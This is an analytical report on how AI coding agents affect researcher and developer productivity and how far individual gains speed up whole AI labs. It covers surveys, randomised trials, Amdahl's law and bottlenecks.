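Seven people are too few to show how common exaggeration is, but respondents like them raise a survey's mean and appear in stories about extraordinary productivity. METR suggests that AI companies also ask managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees are producing. A manager can see the finished work of both heavy and light users, though she may be more generous in judging those she knows are enthusiasts.

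### What METR found wrong with the Opus 4.6 survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6, but not the later poll of 130. Its main concern was a survey question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

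The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write their own percentage.

METR also thought the survey's framing might lead respondents to understate what the model could do. Respondents read that the survey was one of Anthropic's main ways of deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a table containing the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

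Five respondents initially chose an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people who chose the lowest answer. This can bias a result even without any pressure on respondents. If six people misread the question, and three answered too high and three too low, the follow-up could correct only the high answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it read only summaries of the conversations.

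METR rated the sample size a minor problem. It worried more about calibration, meaning how closely people's estimates match reality, because of its experience with developers' estimates in its own trials. It still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The recruitment and framing problems bias answers in opposite directions. Enthusiasts may report larger productivity gains than their colleagues would get, but they may give lower estimates of what the model can do when the wording presents a safety threshold as something nobody expects to reach. The criticisms of sample size and calibration apply to questions about both productivity and capability.

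### Why METR's later trial errs in the other direction

A trial can also lose its keenest users and so understate their gains. In its later randomised experiment, begun in August 2025, METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 open-source developers with a median of ten years' experience.

The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, which is equivalent to working about 1.04x as fast. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, or worked about 1.2x as fast. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so either group could have gained nothing.

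METR distrusts these figures mainly because developers who expected AI to help them a lot stayed out of the study or held back tasks. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

A single missing task of that kind can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If she withholds the 20-hour task, AI cuts the total from 18 hours to 16.2, a saving of 10%.

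Even the 52% may be too high. If she would never have spent 20 hours on the large task without AI, AI let her do something that wasn't previously worth doing, rather than saving her 18 hours of work. The value of the result could be anything from negligible to very large.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the ones that would have taken longest by hand, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

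METR had also cut participants' pay by two-thirds, which probably made it harder to recruit enthusiasts. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble reporting how long each task took, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

The missing people and tasks make METR's estimate of the speedup too low. In the earlier example, where gains fell evenly from 200% to 0%, the average gain in a trial without the keenest fifth of users would be 80% rather than 100%. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the most active users, whose gains matter most for judging how far AI could speed up a lab.

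Researchers in Anthropic's poll used a newer model than the trial did, on different work, and they estimated their own gains, so the two results aren't lower and upper limits for the same quantity. But the contrast between 1.04x or 1.2x and 4x shows how much a study's result depends on which people and tasks it includes.

METR is now considering several other designs, each of which would solve only part of the problem.

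| Design | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI | Short trials may miss long projects |
| METR chooses the tasks | Developers can't withhold the ones that suit AI | The tasks may not resemble their real work |
| Chance decides whether each developer uses AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | Even more enthusiasts may refuse to take part |

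Paying enthusiasts enough to work without AI could be expensive. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $150,000 a year, that would be about $3,600. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and no one had to pay. It suggests a future study in which some participants would actually lose access for a month.

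### Social scientists with and without agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives a clear example of a gap between users and non-users that could have existed before the tool. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. These researchers work outside the AI labs, but like lab staff they write code, analyse data and decide which results are worth pursuing.

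Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects and submitted more grant proposals. But Anthropic found no evidence that they had submitted more new papers to journals.

| Group | Share using coding agents |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% |
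| Political scientists | 25% |
| Public health researchers | 6% |
| Communication researchers | 6% |
| Education researchers | 4% |

These large differences in uptake are a reason to adjust for discipline, since economists may post more working papers than education researchers whether or not they use AI. Anthropic also adjusted for career stage and the week in which people answered, but it doesn't list university among the adjustments. People at top universities were 40% more likely to use agents, and they may also have more funding, assistants and coauthors, which would help them post papers even without AI.

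The survey did not compare users' and non-users' output before the users started using agents. Anthropic acknowledges that the early adopters may already have been more productive, and warns readers not to attribute the differences to the tools.

The timing suggests that users were already posting more papers than non-users before they adopted coding agents. The survey asked about six months of output, but attention to coding agents had surged only about two months before it began. The 75% difference was about half a working paper per person, so comparable non-users must have posted about two-thirds of a paper each. If a typical user had matched the non-users until adopting an agent two months before answering, her rate of posting papers would have had to more than triple to account for the whole gap. Some users surely started earlier, and an agent could help someone finish a paper that was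 nearly ready. But working papers usually take many months, so much of the work behind these papers was probably done before the users adopted agents.

The lack of a gap in journal submissions doesn't settle the question either. Agents may have been too new to affect papers at that stage, or they may be better at starting projects than at finishing them. But if the early adopters were more productive at everything, they probably should have submitted more papers to journals too. They may instead like starting projects and sharing early drafts, and people like that might also be quicker to try an agent.

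The respondents chose to join a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably more interested in AI than most social scientists. Anthropic expects that they use AI more and are more optimistic about it than those who didn't reply. The 20% figure therefore probably overestimates how many researchers use agents, but this selection alone doesn't bias the comparison between users and non-users in a predictable direction.

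Anthropic's survey is the first stage of a larger study, in which researchers receive access to Claude Code at random. This removes the earlier gap, because chance rather than enthusiasm decides who gets the tool. The experiment will still measure the effect on volunteers, some of whom may never use it. If 40% of those offered access use the tool and gain 50%, while the rest ignore it, the average gain among everyone offered access will be 20%. That average is the right figure for predicting the effect of a similar offer, but it doesn't measure how much the other 60% would gain if they used the tool.

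A frontier lab could run a similar experiment without taking AI away from anyone. Labs often let staff use a new model before its public release, so a lab could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams access two weeks before the rest. The waiting teams could keep using the previous model, so enthusiasts would have less reason to refuse to take part. The lab could then compare the two halves' output and check whether the teams that had previously used AI least gained as much as the heaviest users. Two weeks may be too short to detect better research, but it should be long enough to detect whether people finish code or start experiments faster.

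## The case that heavy users show where everyone is heading

Even if today's heavy users gain more from AI assistants than their colleagues would, they may still show how a lab will work in a year. An engineer who runs five agents at once may be unusual, or she may just have started early on a way of working that everyone will adopt.

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation, used the term "lead users" for people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from meeting it. They often build something for themselves because nobody sells it yet, so von Hippel advised manufacturers to study them when planning new products. At a lab, a researcher who starts forty experiments a week needs a fast way to check her agents' results. If she builds one, a colleague who starts two a week may want it once his agents can run more experiments.

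Lead users innovate early because they stand to gain a lot, which also makes them unusual. Von Hippel cautioned that early adopters tend to differ from the people who follow them, and suggested trying lead users' ideas on ordinary users. Lead users are a poor guide if most people never develop the same need, as when one researcher's project consists of hundreds of small, similar experiments. They are also a poor guide if they put up with work that others won't, such as repairing their tools in the evenings.

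A new product can also remove the need. A heavy user may have spent weeks working out how to keep an agent on track during long tasks, but if the next model does this unaided, her colleagues will never have to learn her method. And some heavy users aren't lead users. Someone who leaves agents running overnight to climb a leaderboard hasn't discovered a need that colleagues will later share.

The argument that heavy users show a lab's future has four premises:

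1. Heavy users' gains are real.
2. The gains come mainly from things that colleagues can also have, such as methods, shared instructions and better models, and less from talent or an unusual job.
3. Those things spread quickly.
4. The rest of the staff have work that allows similar gains.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%.

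### Gains at a company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

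The researchers compared developers' output before and after each one started using AI. They used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a control group, to allow for anything that affected the whole company. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters' output was already nearly two standard deviations above everyone else's before they used the tools.

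The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But the researchers attribute only part of that rise to AI.

| What the estimate measures | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Whole rise in output per active developer by April 2026 | 2.09x |
| Part associated with AI at April 2026 levels of use, after allowing for company-wide changes each month (main estimate) | 1.46x |
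| Average effect after starting, using only people who hadn't yet started as the comparison (two methods) | About 1.14x and 1.18x |

Neither of the two lowest estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think both are too low, because these methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the calendar instead of to AI. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about how much.

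The researchers found little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. By April 2026, the increase associated with AI was larger for new features (2.1x) and bug fixes (2.6x) than for pull requests overall (1.8x on the same, looser method). Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how valuable the additional code was.

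After they started using AI, the output of the quarter of developers who used it most rose well above the others', although it had shown no unusual trend beforehand. This is the study's most direct evidence about heavy users, but the researchers sorted people by how much they used AI after starting. A developer whose project suddenly grew would have had more work to give an agent, so her high output could have caused her heavy use.

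These heavy users may also be light users by a frontier lab's standards. The company's average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $856 of inference in a day and a half in August. Between July and April, the company's spending per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The study is therefore good evidence that moderate users gain something, but weak evidence about whether someone who uses $7,000 of inference a day gains more than someone who uses $600.

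### What colleagues can copy

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12% in the main estimate. A further rise of about 31% came with accumulated use, which the researchers measured by the developer's running total of AI-written lines. With looser controls, the effect was 1.51x three months after starting, 1.55x after six months and 1.99x after nine.

If this growth reflects practice, colleagues can probably reach the same gains, but each would need months of use, and copying a file would not be enough. Causation may run partly the other way, since people who ship more code accumulate more AI-written lines. The models also improved over the same months, so a developer with nine months of practice often had a better tool as well as more experience.

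*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that tested more directly whether people can learn a better colleague's methods. It studied 653 people who sold television, phone and internet services at a call centre. The company allocated calls at random, so everyone in a division had the same opportunities, but salespeople at the 75th percentile still brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th.

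For four weeks in 2017, everyone had a randomly chosen partner. Some pairs received worksheets that prompted them to discuss their sales problems and write down each other's advice. Pairs who completed the worksheets were invited to a free lunch together. Other pairs received rewards for raising their joint revenue per call. A third group received both, and a comparison group received neither.

In the version published later that year, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020) report that the meetings raised average sales by more than 15% and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The rewards raised sales only while they were offered. Adding rewards to the meetings made little further difference.

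Low performers gained most when their partner was a high performer, so the high performers' methods seem to have spread to them. The high performers' own sales held steady. Most of the worksheets recorded specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or deal with a failed credit check, while the rest contained only encouragement like "stay positive". The people whose worksheets contained specific advice had the largest lasting gains.

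These salespeople already knew who the best performers were and expected to benefit from their help, but the awkwardness of asking seems to have held them back. One said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers.

A lab that wants light users to learn from heavy ones might therefore do better to pair them than to reward higher token use. But the experiment did not test the fourth premise, because the salespeople all did the same job and took calls from the same pool. A researcher who learns how a colleague directs ten agents may not have work for that many.

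Labs can also pass on methods through saved skills. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of all active Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. The growth came mostly from custom skills and from plugins, which connect Codex to other software. OpenAI's staff, 96.2% of whom used a skill, also used custom skills and plugins the most.

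This is good evidence that people have a way to share methods, but not that heavy users' methods are spreading this way, since preinstalled skills count too. OpenAI could learn more by measuring how often people use a skill that a colleague wrote, and whether their tasks then succeed more often.

Heavy users may not be able to put everything they know into a skill. One of them can write down the steps for checking a training run, but she may not realise that she also distrusts any result that arrives unusually fast. A colleague who watched her work for an hour might notice and ask why.

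### How quickly use has spread inside OpenAI

The fastest recorded change in how a lab's staff use AI was the switch to Codex in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments in spring 2026. Codex's share of the average employee's tokens in those departments rose from about 20% to about 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions.

In a talk that OpenAI (2026) published in July, Drew Johnston and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that whole departments had switched to mostly using agents within two or three weeks. They said Codex had long been capable of many of the tasks, but departments needed a champion and a willingness to rethink how they worked. If they are right, the change that spring came more from the spread of methods and enthusiasm than from a better model.

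Johnston's experience is a small example. He joined OpenAI in January from a job where he wrote and tested all his code by hand, and by July he hadn't written any by hand for a couple of months. His talent presumably hadn't changed much, but his colleagues, tools and encouragement had. He was probably quicker to change than most, though, since he is an economist who chose to join an AI company and study its coding agent.

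Differences between OpenAI and its customers also suggest that use depends on more than the model. In June, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% at outside organisations and 16.5% on personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model could do, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They point to other factors, including access to files, managers' expectations and workers' skills. Some of these can spread to other companies, but OpenAI's staff also do different work and can use new models before customers do. Chatterji raised the same doubt in the talk, asking how far OpenAI shows what future use will look like and how far it is just an unusual organisation.

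### Fewer questions between colleagues

Methods may spread more slowly if colleagues talk less, and people at both OpenAI and Anthropic now take many of their questions to AI. At OpenAI, attendance at troubleshooting sessions and posts in a main internal support channel have both fallen. Some employees Anthropic interviewed in August 2025 described a similar change. One said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. Another said they worked far more with Claude than with any colleague.

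The decline may be smaller than these accounts suggest. The Anthropic employee who sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude also said they asked far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in total would still ask colleagues ten if 80% went to Claude, or five if 90% did. About half of Anthropic's interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

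The questions that people stopped asking at OpenAI were also mostly about experiments and research infrastructure, not about how to use agents. Staff may still exchange advice about agents elsewhere, and Johnston and Chatterji describe a lot of this advice. But people also learn methods by accident. A researcher who asked a colleague for help with a failed run might have seen how the colleague briefed three agents to look for the cause. If her own agent fixes the run, she gets her answer sooner but doesn't see the better method.

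AI can also remove the awkwardness that kept the salespeople from asking for help. One Anthropic employee liked being able to ask Claude without feeling bad about taking up a colleague's time. But Claude can't pass on a colleague's method that nobody has written down, so a lab whose staff ask each other less may need to arrange conversations that once happened without planning.

### Whether other people's work allows similar gains

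The mandate study gives mixed evidence on whether AI also suits the work of heavy users' colleagues. Seniority seems to have mattered little among engineers.

| Group | Estimated rise in output after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |
| Work in repositories created since 2022 | 44% |
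| Work in older repositories | 12% |

The differences among the four groups of engineers could be due to chance, and the sample contains only 16 principal engineers. The managers' percentage gain is large partly because many of them had shipped little code before. A manager who goes from two pull requests a month to 3.7 gains about 86%, while an engineer who goes from 20 to 25.4 gains 27% but adds about three times as many pull requests.

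The age of the code mattered more. The 12% for older repositories could be due to chance, but the difference between old and new is statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from age. Either way, an engineer who maintains a program from 2012 shouldn't expect to match a heavy user who works on new services, even if she copies everything he does.

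People's present jobs don't fix how much they can use agents, because they can also find new work for them. Johnston described a chief of staff at OpenAI with no programming experience who had to organise a spreadsheet of about 500 applications to a research programme. She used Codex to build a website where reviewers could read, rate and comment on them. The team would otherwise have used the spreadsheet, so the gain was a quicker and more pleasant review, which is useful but worth less than the engineering time such a website would once have taken.

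People who use AI in similar ways can therefore gain very different amounts from it. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer each work 40 hours a week and generate 90% of their AI tokens with an agent, so that OpenAI's chart of token shares would show them as fully converged. The engineer gives the agent 20 hours' worth of work and spends five hours directing it, so she finishes her usual week's work in 25 hours, 1.6 times as fast as before. The lawyer gives it four hours' worth and spends two hours checking the results, so he finishes his in 38 hours, about 1.05 times as fast.

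Some of a heavy user's gain may also depend on her colleagues not being heavy users. When one engineer triples her output, her colleagues can review the extra code without much trouble. At the mandate company, almost everyone produced more. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly, though that figure wouldn't capture slower damage to the code. At a lab that wouldn't accept less human review, later users might gain less than the first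 ones did.

The researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company had nearly every advantage, including unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and leaders who pushed hard for adoption. A frontier lab shares most of these advantages and gets better models sooner, so the bound is more relevant to an ordinary software company than to OpenAI or Anthropic. But few companies of either kind can give everyone new code to work on.

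### Better models as the simpler explanation

Anthropic's surveys seem to show ordinary staff catching up with heavy users. In August 2025, only 14% of respondents said that Claude more than doubled their output. By March 2026, the median estimate among research staff was about 4x. If the answers are comparable, the typical respondent in March had passed the level that set the company's "power users" apart seven months earlier.

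The August survey and the March poll are only loosely comparable. In August, people chose from ranges that ended at "more than 100%", which may have made doubling seem exceptional. In March, they estimated their output with AI as a multiple of what it would be without it. The August survey covered product teams as well as researchers, while the March poll covered only research teams. The March respondents also had a much better model, Claude Mythos Preview.

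The timing also suggests that the spread of methods was not the main cause. In February 2026, a small group of Anthropic staff estimated a median gain equivalent to 2x with Claude Opus 4.6. The 4x median came a month later. Methods are unlikely to have spread fast enough to double the typical estimate in a month, so most of the difference is probably due to the new model or to changes in who answered and how.

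The main objection to treating heavy users as a leading indicator is that a better model can raise everyone's use and output at once, even if nobody learns anything from the colleagues who were heavy users early on. Future use and output at the lab would then depend on how good the next model was, and studying today's heavy users would be much less useful for predicting either.

The mandate study shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations afterwards. The researchers tested whether output jumped when Anthropic released each of three new models. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, a month they treated as having no launch. The fake release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. They took this as a sign that their method was detecting the steep rise in AI use across the company, and concluded they couldn't attribute the gains to particular models.

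### A test that gives both groups the same model

A lab could separate the spread of methods from the effect of better models by giving some light users help from heavy users while everyone has the same model. It would assign whole teams at random, so that people who received help wouldn't pass it on to teammates in the comparison group. In half of the teams, each light user would spend an hour a week working on their own tasks with a heavy user, and would receive the heavy user's saved skills. The other teams would carry on as usual.

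The lab should measure finished work rather than tokens. Reviewers who don't know which team produced the work could judge it. A third group that received only the skills would show how much of the benefit depends on conversation.

The test should also run for several months, because gains at the mandate company were still growing nine months after people started. No lab would keep the same model for that long, so every team should get the new model on the same day. The table shows invented results for light users, as multiples of what they would produce without AI.

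| Light users | Old model | New model, if the methods still help | New model, if it makes the methods unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Help from heavy users | 1.5x | 2.1x | 1.8x |

With the old model, the help raises output by about 15%, so heavy users know something their colleagues can learn. If the difference persists with the new model, it is worth finding out what the heaviest users do and teaching it to everyone. If it disappears, light users would have caught up just as well by waiting.

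## From individual gains to the pace of the whole lab

How much AI speeds up a whole lab depends on how its employees' work fits together, as well as on how much AI helps each of them. The same individual gains can nearly double a team's output or leave it unchanged.

### Ten people, three totals

Suppose ten people did equal amounts of work before AI. Two of them now work at 4x, six at 1.5x, and two, who decline AI, at 1x. If each works alone on separate projects, the team's gain is the ordinary average of their speedups (s):

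total gain = (s1 + s2 + … + s10) / 10 = (2 × 4 + 6 × 1.5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 1.9x

Now suppose they share one project, which passes through all ten in turn and used to spend a week with each. The heavy users now take a quarter of a week each, the six moderate users two-thirds of a week each, and the other two still a full week each. The project takes 6.5 weeks instead of ten. If f is each person's share of the original time, here a tenth:

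speedup = 1 / (f1/s1 + f2/s2 + … + f10/s10) = 1 / 0.65 = 1.54x

Finally, suppose a steady flow of projects passes through all ten people, each of whom used to handle one project a week with no time to spare. The team can finish projects only as fast as its slowest member handles them. If c is the number of projects a week each person could handle before AI:

projects per week = the smallest of (c1 × s1, c2 × s2, …, c10 × s10) = 1

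The team still finishes one project a week. The heavy users could handle four, but they either sit idle three-quarters of the time or start work that nobody downstream can finish.

This result would change if the two who decline AI had spare time. If they had previously been busy for only 60% of the week, they could handle 1.67 projects a week without AI, and the six moderate users would then set the limit, at 1.5.

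When people at the start of a process speed up and those at the end don't, individual projects can take longer than before. A reviewer who can check 10 changes a week but receives 15 will have 50 waiting after 10 weeks. A new change will then wait five weeks for review, even if an agent wrote it in an hour.

### Amdahl's law

The single-project calculation is a general form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In its usual form, a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

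speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding took half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.82 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

The law applies when people still do the same work, but faster coding can change what they do. A team that used to spend two weeks debating which of three designs to build might now build all three in two days and compare them. AI would then have shortened the decision as well as the coding, so the project could finish sooner than the law predicts from the coding speedup alone.

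### Which calculation fits which part of a lab

Researchers who explore separate questions on small models and engineers who build tools for their own use come closest to working independently. Adding up their gains is reasonable as long as they don't compete for the same chips or need the same person's approval.

A single improvement to a major model is more like the shared project. OpenAI describes a process in which researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. Some steps can overlap, so adding up their times may overstate how long the project takes.

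Code review, access to the computing cluster and safety checks resemble the steady flow, because many projects need the same people or machines. The core training run does too, because it can include only so many new ideas.

A lab usually combines all three. Ten researchers working independently may produce 19 promising ideas in the time they once took to produce ten, but the next training run may have room for only five. The extra ideas still help, because the lab can choose the best five of 19 instead of the best five of ten. That probably makes the next model somewhat better, but not 1.9 times as good.

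### When helping a reluctant colleague is worth more

A manager of the ten people could help a heavy user become faster or help someone who declines AI reach 1.5x. The better choice depends on how their work is connected.

| Change | Separate projects | One shared project | Steady flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90x | 1.54x | 1x |
| One heavy user goes from 4x to 8x | 2.30x | 1.57x | 1x |
| One reluctant person goes from 1x to 1.5x | 1.95x | 1.62x | 1x |
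| Both reluctant people go from 1x to 1.5x | 2.00x | 1.71x | 1.5x |

With separate projects, doubling the heavy user's speed adds eight times as much output as helping one reluctant colleague. In the shared project, helping the colleague is worth more because it saves a third of a week. The heavy user takes only a quarter of a week in total, so speeding up her work can't save more than that. A reluctant colleague would save a quarter of a week by reaching only 1.33x.

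In the steady flow, helping only one of the two reluctant people doesn't raise output, because the other still handles only one project a week. Helping both raises output by half. A manager who trained one of them and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the training didn't work.

A lab's bottlenecks are the points where finished work waits for the next person, and someone who declines to use AI isn't necessarily at one of them. If reviewers have a three-week backlog and a researcher who avoids agents never keeps anyone waiting, persuading her to use them won't help the lab release anything sooner.

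The person at the bottleneck may also be right that AI wouldn't make her faster. The lab could then hire a second person for her step or move some of it to colleagues with spare time. If all ten people could do every step at their own speed, the lab's output would rise to 1.9 projects a week, the same gain as with separate projects. In practice, a heavy user who is fast at writing training code may be slow at reviewing security, so the gain from sharing the work would probably be smaller.

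### From code to released software

The best evidence on how individual gains shrink comes from outside the labs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows developers' work on GitHub from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program that others can use. The table shows the estimated combined effects of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
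|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Each generation of tools increased code output much more than releases. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

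The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They did not compare adopters with current non-adopters because many of those might have been using AI privately. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same analysis on non-AI coding tools as a check. But developers chose when to adopt, so self-selection could still have inflated the estimates.

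To explain the shrinking gains, the researchers model each stage as combining the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the scarcer input limits output, as in the steady flow. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite and gains add up, as with separate projects. The shared-project formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

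The estimate of 0.25 therefore falls between the shared project and the steady flow. Applied to the ten people, it would give:

total gain = (average of 1/s³)^(−1/3) = 1.38x

This is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated the elasticity for stages of software production, not for people in a lab.

The number of releases may also understate the gain. With 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, each release contains about 2.2 times as many commits as before. If those commits are useful, each release may be a bigger improvement than before.

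However, the researchers found little sign that consumer use had increased. The number of new apps rose in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less in Google's Play Store, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have needed more time to discover them.

Neither explanation would apply in the same way to a lab's internal tools, which colleagues can start using the same day. The study doesn't cover internal software, which probably includes most of the code that lab researchers write. It is good evidence that coding can speed up more than the stages that follow it, but its 30% figure is not a forecast for a lab.

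### Review and experiments inside the labs

One such limit is human review, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic now that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. The software company with the "2x" mandate had the same problem and coped by having people review a smaller share of the code.

Anthropic also reports a bottleneck outside engineering. Its employees now come up with far more ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Helping the most prolific people produce more would mainly add to this surplus, so the company would gain more from choosing better among the ideas it already has.

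OpenAI's main measure of research activity, the number of experiments per active experimenter, is closer to research progress than lines of code are. It reached its highest level in August 2026, but computing power had also grown. If each experimenter runs 50% more experiments with 50% more computing power, the added computing power alone could explain the rise. Researchers might also run more experiments by making each one smaller. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to publish the number of experiments and the computing power each one used, and preferably how many of them changed a decision.

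OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It also thinks computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work as reasons research may speed up less than individual tasks do.

When one project hits a bottleneck, researchers can sometimes switch to another. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts, fell by 59.2%. But allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready. Those experiments were probably less valuable than the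 ones they replaced, so progress probably slowed even though most of the freed computing power was reused.

Press reports can also present a measure of effort as a measure of output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work. But OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced.

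### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct estimate of how much a whole lab has sped up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

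It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9x the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x).

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because an individual's gain isn't the same as a faster company.

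Under Amdahl's law, a 12x gain on about 55% of the work and no gain on the rest would make the work 2x faster overall. But bottlenecks may explain only part of the gap between the two figures. Employees may have overestimated their gains, and those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic. Benchmark scores also measure something different from research output. If each further improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need much more than twice the research to improve its models twice as fast.

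The doubling is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Its estimate from the index ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included models from every developer. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

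METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1x to 2x, and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8x.

That distinction affects how Anthropic's statements compare with METR's. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The following month, it said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its system card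 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

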